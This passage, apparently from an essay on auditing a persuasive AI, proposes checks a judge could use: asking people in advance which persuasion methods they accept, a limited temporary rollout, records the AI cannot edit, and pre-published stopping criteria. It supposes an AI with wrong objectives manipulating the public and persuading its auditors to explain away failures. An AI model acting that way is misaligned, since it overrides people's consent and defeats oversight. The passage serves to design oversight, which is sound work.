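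The judge could also ask people, before the AI arrives, which methods of persuasion they would accept. Most might welcome a leaflet and a conversation but object to daily reminders or to an approach through their children. The judge could later compare these answers with what the AI did, without relying on the views of people the AI had already influenced. But people can't foresee every method, and someone may reasonably come to accept one they had ruled out.

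These checks take time, and they are of limited use if the AI has already made lasting changes to everyone. The AI should therefore start in a few towns with a temporary version of the enhancement, and expand only if the results are good. Hackenburg and colleagues warn that an AI with the wrong objectives could use persuasion on the people who audit it. To guard against this, the judge should work from records that the AI can't edit, avoid discussing the findings with it, and publish in advance which results would stop the programme. Otherwise the AI could explain away a fall from 40% to 5%, and the judge might believe it.
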